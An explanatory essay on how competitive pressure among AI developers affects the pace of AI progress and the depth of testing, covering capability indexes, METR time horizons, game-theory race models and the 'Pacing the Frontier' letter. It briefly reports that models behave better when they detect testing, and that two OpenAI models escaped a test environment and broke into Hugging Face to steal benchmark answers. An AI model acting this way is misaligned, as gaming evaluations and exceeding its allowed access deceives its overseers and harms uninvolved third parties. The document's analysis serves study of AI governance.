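# Competitive pressure, the pace of AI development and the depth of scientific scrutiny

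## What pace and scrutiny mean, and how each is measured

AI companies compete for customers, staff and capital. States compete for a technological lead, and researchers compete to publish first. Much of the argument over AI governance is about whether this competition harms safety by making AI systems arrive faster than people can understand them.

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. *Pace* means how fast the capabilities of the best models rise, and how often developers train and release new ones. *Scrutiny* means the work of finding out what a model can do, why it does it and how it fails. Counting tests is not enough to tell whether scrutiny is keeping up with pace, because a developer may test more each year and still understand its newest model less well than the one before.

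### Four layers of scrutiny

Developers are the first to scrutinise their models. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and report the results at release in a document called a system card. Developers know their models best, but they also choose the tests and have a release date to meet.

Outside evaluators check that work. In May 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that METR found fault with the sample size and framing of a survey of model use. People who read only Anthropic's report had only the company's interpretation of that survey.

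Peer review and replication bring in the wider research community, which can recompute a published result if the data are public. The fourth layer is explanation, in which researchers look inside a model for the computations that produce its behaviour. This matters because a model's behaviour during testing can be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them, and that they can and do behave better as a result.

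### The capability index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and none tracks progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near the top. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Methods of this kind estimate the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. For a companion index of mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

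σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)),

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ the question's difficulty, *a*ⱼ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ a curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, sits at 130, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, at 150.

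Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change in pace to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. Both analyses show the pace roughly doubling. Lee later reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, close to the 165 obtained by extending the 14-point trend to the model's release in September 2026.

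Frequent model releases can look like faster progress even when progress hasn't sped up, so Epoch repeated its April analysis with scores interpolated day by day and still found an acceleration. The acceleration appeared in three of Epoch's four measures, which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where developers have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

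The choice of tests also affects the measured pace. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch's trend, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. The outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's figures, so the two results are not independent. A public index also misses whatever a developer keeps private, such as the unreleased models that METR linked to faster progress inside Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

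### How often the lead changes hands

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 successive leaders from then to June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The longest of those stays, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times. That is true of models, but the leading company changed only nine times in the table that Epoch AI published with its September data. In the other eight cases, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI led for three stretches of roughly six or seven months each, separated by Google DeepMind leads of 16 days and then 23 days. A company that watches this table therefore has less reason to panic over a lost week than the seven-week figure suggests.

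Even nine may be too many, because Epoch treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and some of the gaps fall within the margin of error. Epoch also refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the method itself. In Epoch's count of leaders, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was still first in June 2026, at 161.3 against 161.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The September edition puts Claude Fable 5 ahead by less than a point. The leader also differs by field. Lee's figures put GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first in software engineering.

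### The time horizon

METR measures pace in human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then run a model six times on each. They fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on that curve. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

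*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. By November 2026, the doubling time usually cited was four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. They were unreliable because the suite had few long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and according to Todd the longest took 30 hours. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires failures near that length. A model that completes most of the longest tasks produces few such failures, so a handful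 of results, or a mistake in the human timings, can shift the estimate by hours. In March METR (2026) had said that errors in the timings might be inflating the best models' horizons. It roughly estimated that correcting the errors would reduce those horizons by 30 per cent, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

Outside researchers have since reworked the numbers, which is an example of the third layer of scrutiny. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carries the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, argues that multiplying task length by the same factor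 does not always add the same difficulty. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly alike in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The growth rate is therefore more robust than any single model's horizon, but a doubling in one year may not represent the same increase in difficulty as a doubling in another.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark implies, and that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The OpenAI trend covers only four months at one company,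 but it provides a kind of evidence that benchmarks cannot.

METR responded in November 2026 with a new round of evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially while models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. So there is good evidence of a fast pace on tasks that a computer can mark, but little on other tasks.

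### Why scrutiny has no index

Nobody has built a comparable scale for scrutiny. A capability index works because many models are scored on the same tests. Scrutiny is meant to find unknown flaws, and since no one knows how many flaws a model has, no one can say what share of them testers have found. The four layers of scrutiny also produce different kinds of results (a test score, a critical review, a failed replication, an account of a mechanism), and there is no obvious way to put these on one scale. Much of the work also happens inside companies that don't have to publish it.

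Researchers fall back on proxies, and each can mislead:

- **Testing days** count the time that evaluators have with a model before its release. They measure effort, and a better-equipped team may find more in fewer days.
- **Access** describes what evaluators may examine: the public product, a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, or its internal parameters. It sets a limit on what they can find, but they may not use all of it.
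- **Disclosure** counts what developers publish. A longer system card may describe shallower tests.
- **Error rates in published work** show how often other researchers find mistakes. A rising rate can mean worse papers or more diligent checkers.

METR's routine shows why calendar time still matters. The thousand or so runs needed to measure one model's horizon should take about a day, but METR says the process takes at least one to two weeks in practice, because tasks break and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI released a new numbered version every eight weeks on average. METR warns that it may skip some releases entirely, and after its May 2026 update, its list of recent models without a horizon included GPT-5.5, which had come out in April.

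People who summarise the field have the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that progress is outrunning the evaluations meant to measure it, and mentions growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks. The leaders of the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began to issue interim updates because one report a year could not keep up. These are signs of strain, but they do not show that competition caused it.

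### Three kinds of competition and one dilemma

Firms compete for revenue, skilled staff and investment, and a place at the top of a public ranking helps with all of them. States, chiefly the United States and China, compete for economic and military advantage. Every model to lead Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Researchers compete for *priority*, credit for being first to publish a result. Their rivalry affects pace less directly, but it shapes how carefully anyone checks the findings that developers and governments rely on.

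The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how such rivalry could harm every competitor. Suppose developers A and B each choose between testing a model fully and cutting the tests to release sooner. The numbers below are invented, and each combines a developer's profit with its share of any harm, so higher is better.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
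| **A cuts testing** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests fully, A does better by cutting tests (4 against 3). If B cuts, A still does better by cutting (2 against 1). B faces the same payoffs, so both cut and each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had tested fully. This can happen even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger. The same table applies to two states deciding whether to slow down, or two research groups deciding whether to check a result once more before they publish.

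The conclusion depends on the payoff of 4. Suppose instead that customers or courts punish a developer that cuts testing alone, so that it gets 2.5. Now the best reply to a rival that tests is to test, and both can settle at 3 if each trusts the other to do so. If either expects the other to cut testing, both still end at 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Whether real developers face a 4 or a 2.5 is an empirical question. Stanford HAI observes that, as the best models become closer in performance, competition is moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness. That shift could favour either payoff, since buyers who want reliability reward testing but those who want a low price may not.

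There are five views in this debate. Some people think rivalry pushes developers to check less, because each expects the others to skip the same checks. Others accept the race and want careful developers to stay ahead so they can set standards and encounter new dangers first. People who think mainly about states argue that a country that slows down will lose its lead, and its influence over the rules, to one that does not. Advocates of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and study, expect many rivals and outsiders to scrutinize models more than a few closed companies would. Critics of academic incentives focus on the research system, which they think rewards publishing first over checking.

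## The view that rivalry pushes developers to check less

People can hold this view without thinking that AI developers are reckless, because it rests on developers' incentives. A developer that releases a model a month early keeps all the customers, revenue and standing it gains from the extra month. If the model causes harm, the developer bears only part of it, and users and bystanders bear the rest.

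Competition can lead developers to test less than they would all prefer, which economists call a collective-action problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that another month of testing would prevent $1 billion of expected harm (the size of the harm times its probability), of which $100 million would fall on the developer. A developer that tested alone would lose $300 million in sales to its rivals, so it skips the month. If every developer tested for the month, none would lose customers to another, and the delay might cost each of them only $50 million. Each would be $50 million better off, but no developer can achieve this by acting alone.

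### Testing as a collective-action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They call development responsible if most people would tolerate the risk of harm and the evidence for the estimate of that risk is good enough. A model that happens to be safe but that nobody has tested properly doesn't qualify.

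Meeting this standard takes money and time. Time matters most when coming first is worth much more than coming second. This may be the case if the first company can keep users who would find it hard to switch, or secure scarce hardware and researchers before its rivals do. Suppose one company cuts its testing to move faster. Its rivals are then more likely to finish behind, so they cut their own testing to catch up. Once every company has cut its testing, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been if none had, but they are all building riskier systems. In the extreme case, companies keep cutting until winning is barely worth it for the winner.

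Askell and colleagues don't object to competition in general. A price war, like a race to cut testing, is a collective-action problem for the companies in it, but it benefits their customers. A race to cut testing can hurt the public as well as the companies. Rivals could agree on a minimum of testing and still compete on everything else.

Would a company keep to such a minimum without knowing what its rival will do? Askell and colleagues answer with a comparison of expected payoffs. Let *p* be the probability, in developer A's judgement, that developer B will test fully. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where cutting alone pays 4, A does better by cutting whatever *p* is, so more trust between the two changes nothing. In the assurance game, where cutting alone pays 2.5, A expects

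- 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from testing fully, and
- 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* from cutting its tests.

A therefore does better by testing if *p* is above two-thirds. Its best choice now depends on how much it trusts B to test and how much it loses by testing alone. If the payoff for testing alone rises from 1 to 1.5, A needs to be only a little more than 50 per cent confident that B will test.

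The problem is worse when competitors are close, because a small cut in testing may then decide who is ahead. OpenAI recognised this danger in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people).

The argument depends on a real advantage from being first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not exist. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think this often outweighs the benefits of going first. The frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's capability index are consistent with being first mattering a lot or very little. A lead that lasts seven weeks may not be worth much risk, but companies that can overtake each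 other that quickly are also very close competitors.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them, and that society may need a way to buy time. But they also wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support international work on the technical tools and institutions that would allow the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

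The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and Willison later put the number at 1,324. A first-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. The others included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter and that Meta declined to comment.

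That headline goes further than the letter. The signatories wanted the means to slow down, but Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to do so now. They also did not write that their employers were skipping tests. Some came closer to saying that in individual comments collected by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought that competition by default rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. His colleague Micah Carroll worried that work on reducing risks would fall behind, with significantly more dangerous models arriving every couple of weeks.

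The signatories see the pressure from the inside, which makes them good witnesses to it, but they are also a small and self-selected group. In the same post, thezvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. Their employers also had a stake in the wording. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company caught in a collective-action problem would be expected to lobby for a rule that binds everyone, but so would a company that hoped such a rule would hold back its challengers. The letter is therefore strong evidence that insiders feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence that they test less as a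 result. Reports of shortened testing are more direct evidence of that.

The letter may also have changed the situation it describes. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Askell and colleagues had argued that companies may fail to cooperate simply because each wrongly believes the others don't share its concern. That belief is harder to hold when senior people at four rival companies sign the same text. This raises *p* in the payoff calculation above, which helps only if developers face the payoff of 2.5 rather than 4.

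### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to examine how far competing teams would cut safety if each knew exactly what it stood to lose. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

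The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's win 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

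Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. So it undercuts the leader if

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

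The leader can be as safe as *d*/*e* without tempting its rival to overtake, and no safer. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses the smaller of *d*/*e* and 1. The probability of disaster is whatever remains:

| Leader's advantage *d* | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The other team gets 0.2 if it stays behind (half of 0.4) and at best 0.2 if it overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it has no reason to try to overtake. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the other team would get 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would try to overtake.

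The more capable team wins in every cell of the table, so the cut in safety does not change who comes first. The leader cuts safety only to stop the other team from overtaking, and does so even though it would lose the entire prize in a disaster. In the invented example of the testing month, developers were careless partly because the harm would fall on other people. Here rivalry is enough to make them careless, as long as the teams are close in capability and mind losing.

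### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other situations. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In the other, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought the second situation was close to that of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Their formulas give the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have. For two teams, with two choices of *µ* and *e*, the results are:

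| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, a team that knows nothing has no reason to cut safety. Suppose both teams are completely safe and one of them lowers its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points. But it had a 50 per cent chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster. That is a loss of 5 points, which cancels out the gain.

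When both teams can see each other's capabilities, they know when the race is close, and a small cut in safety is then enough to decide who wins. In three-quarters of races the leader's capability lead is less than 1, and in all of those races it gives up some safety. Very large leads in other races can't make up for this, because a leader that is already completely safe can't become any safer.

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The results only partly support this. Knowing nothing is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but in the bottom row it can be safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only its own capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it is weak, and when *µ* is small every team is weak. If the teams also don't mind losing very much,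 knowing each other's capabilities makes them safer, because a team that is behind can see that catching up isn't worth the risk.

More competitors usually raise the risk. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 42 to 67 per cent when every team knows every team's capability. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large, because with many teams the winner is unlikely to be a weak one. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to a little over 1 per cent.

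Real developers can see one another's scores on public benchmarks, so they are closer to the situation in which everyone knows everything. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the dangerous information is about capability, so this is not a reason for developers to publish less about their AI systems in general. Askell and colleagues want companies to be open about how carefully they develop AI, because that gives rivals a reason to trust them. A system card contains both kinds of information, but a developer could report its safety tests in detail without advertising how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

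Enmity can change as well. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. If every developer promised half of those profits to causes they all value as much as their own profits, enmity would fall by half. With a lead of 0.2 and an initial enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would drop from 80 to 60 per cent.

These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The model has a single race with a single prize, and each extra unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Real developers release one AI model after another and can see how rivals behaved last time. Askell and colleagues note that repetition usually makes cooperation easier, since a company that skimps on safety now can expect others to retaliate later, but they add that very rapid progress could leave little time for this. In 2026, researchers used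 economic models and experiments to study more closely when competitors hurry and when they hold back.

### Do customers and courts punish careless developers?

The main objection is that companies in many industries compete fiercely and still sell safe products. Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, and a company that hurts people loses its reputation and may have to pay damages. By this argument, developers that skimp on testing hurt themselves, and the payoff for being the only one to do so is closer to 2.5 than to 4.

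Askell and colleagues take this view seriously and ask why drug companies, which also gain a great deal from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers together penalize drug companies for their failures. If that is right, rivalry leads to careless testing only where these penalties are weak.

The penalties for some faults in AI systems are probably strong enough to make developers check for them. A business that buys a coding assistant will soon notice if it breaks working programs, and can switch to a competitor. But customers can't learn much from experience about a very rare failure. They can't inspect a model to find out how likely the failure is, and the developer may not know either. If the first such failure is a catastrophe, customers will learn that the product is unsafe only after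 the harm is done.

Courts have a different problem with very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Imagine a company worth $100 billion whose model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would prevent expected damage worth five times its price, but the company would lose money by buying it. Insurance doesn't fully solve this, since the damage may be too large for an insurer as well.

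Delay weakens the penalties further. A company earns money from sales right away, whereas a court case may take years. People who are not yet born can't sue or take their business elsewhere. If AI progresses very quickly, a company might gain a decisive advantage before a court reaches a verdict.

Some harms also fall on people who never bought the product. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face had no part in the test. The episode partly supports the objection, because Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. But the pause came after the damage, and Nolan notes that Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI linked it to its own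 testing. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed, and OpenAI would then have had less reason to pause.

Governments can penalize developers where customers and courts don't. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Delays like these are expensive enough to change a developer's decisions. But she also reports that the administration was acting with few rules and little transparency. A developer has little reason to pay for more testing if it can't tell whether the results will affect the government's decision.

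## The view that careful developers should stay in front

Dario Amodei signed the July letter and agrees that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he also runs one of the competing companies. People who share his position see no contradiction, because they think several companies and countries can build powerful AI. If the careful ones drop out, they argue, the others will build it anyway and with fewer precautions.

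That would justify taking part, but not trying to lead. Supporters of staying at or near the front also argue that a careful leader can change how its rivals behave, and that people can't learn how powerful AI systems fail without such systems to study.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls the first idea a race to the top. He restated it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), writing that a company that develops a safety technique can publish it, and others can then use it without paying for the research. Recruits also put pressure on other companies. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in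 the media.

In the payoff table for developers A and B, losing recruits and customers would lower the payoff for a developer that cuts tests while its rival keeps testing. Published methods make testing cheaper. If they added 1.5 to each payoff for testing, a developer whose rival tests would get 4.5 for testing and 4 for cutting, and one whose rival cuts would get 2.5 for testing and 2 for cutting, so testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

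This recruiting effect works only for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can tell whether a company publishes safety research, but not whether it tested its last model enough. Amodei's account is also hard to check, because he calls the practice "X" and doesn't say which practices spread this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates may praise X to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

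At least one developer has clearly copied another's commitment. In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent examiners with access like an employee's. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Amodei argues that a careful company should lead because it can do more to raise other companies' standards from the front, though he adds that it can still do so to some extent from behind. He also acknowledges the drawback that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

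There is some evidence from China of how much a leader speeds up the developers behind it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and pick up ideas from blog posts and parties. A leader's American rivals can do some of this too, so the leader probably speeds them up as well, although nobody has a comparable estimate for them.

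Followers that catch up also make it harder for the leader to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gives up safety as its lead shrinks, so the model supports this view when the careful developer is far ahead but gives it little support when the lead is small.

### How safety frameworks spread

The spread of safety frameworks is a larger test of the race to the top. A safety framework is a written policy that sets out which safeguards a developer will require at different levels of capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

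Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The commitments extended to 16 companies an approach that one company had adopted as its own policy eight months earlier.

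That is fast, but it isn't clear that recruits and customers were responsible. Governments organised the summit and asked for the promises. *How we think about safety and alignment* also describes OpenAI's own framework as a leading model that helped to inspire the Seoul commitments. Anthropic was not in front when it published its policy, since GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index throughout 2023. If Anthropic did start the trend, it did so without leading, which weakens the case that a careful company has to lead.

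The followers generally copied the form, naming dangerous capabilities and setting out what would happen when a model reached them, but their frameworks differed in which dangers they covered and how firmly they committed the company. OpenAI's first version covered weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Meta's, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Google DeepMind published its framework before it was ready to apply it, which it aimed to do by early 2025. Some developers have since weakened their frameworks.

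Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. His example is Anthropic's response to SB 53, a California law that requires developers to disclose their safety procedures. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, give the state one document and work from another.

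Even so, a document with little substance gives outsiders something to check. Mowshowitz says the reports developers publish are often alarming or embarrassing to the developers. METR could criticize Anthropic's February risk report only because Anthropic had written it.

### Why scrutiny may need capable models

The second argument for staying in front is that many failures appear only in capable models, so the companies with the best models can learn the most about safety. This argument doesn't depend on rivals copying anything.

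Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses this claim to explain why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 but favours slowing down now. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying them to prevent such failures would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show these failures, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

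Scott Alexander had set out the reasoning behind this in 2023 in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten. If careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, they can slow down for two years once without being overtaken. Slowing down early would give researchers two more years with weak models, while waiting until just before models become dangerous would give them two more years with the models that matter. On this reasoning, careful developers should keep going at full speed until that point and then use up their lead.

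Alexander was sceptical, and his objections are still good. For the strategy to work, careful developers must win a lead and keep it, and he pointed out that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months. They must also slow down later instead of using their lead to sell more products. And time shortly before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) must be worth much more than time now. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for superintelligence on the prediction site Metaculus moved from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought this was partly an overreaction. But if racing had caused the whole change and produced a two-year lead, 12 years of preparation would have been lost, and each year of the lead would have to be worth six of the lost years.

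Alexander and Amodei disagree about how much researchers could have learned in 2023. The safety researchers Alexander spoke to were busy with existing models and wanted to understand them before the next generation arrived. One thought that speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on, but no longer did. Amodei is probably right that a year of study is worth more now, since no model of 2023 could have broken into Hugging Face. But study in the earlier years still had some value, especially for methods that take a long time to develop.

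### Gradual release as a way of learning

OpenAI goes further than Amodei's argument about capable models and holds that the public should use them too. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote for OpenAI in 2023, argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because people can experience the benefits and harms of weaker systems while the stakes are low, governments can write rules, and developers can correct their mistakes. The aim is to avoid leaving society with "one shot to get it right". Altman also wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

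In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains what this view assumes about progress. OpenAI now believes that progress is continuous, so each system gives lessons for the next. If AI were instead to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, today's systems would offer little practice for that moment, and it would make sense to treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. Under its approach, which it calls *iterative deployment*, OpenAI releases a system, watches how people use it, and improves the safeguards.

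There is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught and that appeared when OpenAI's own staff used a model for long tasks. Because this use was limited and internal, it supports the claim that developers need capable models doing real work, but it is much weaker evidence that they need to release them to everyone. Public release exposes a model to far more people and tasks, including people trying to misuse it, but any failures the developer missed can then affect the public.

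Release can also speed up the development of the next model. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI needs to see its technology in the real world and get feedback from users to develop it further. The same feedback can improve both safeguards and capability. Whether it helps scrutiny keep up depends on which improves faster, and Altman wrote in 2023 that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress.

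The case for gradual release also does not establish how quickly one model should follow another. Alexander argued that a company serious about learning from each release would wait to release the next model until researchers had learned what they could and society had adapted. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Its eight-week cycle in 2025 and 2026 left even less time for learning and adaptation.

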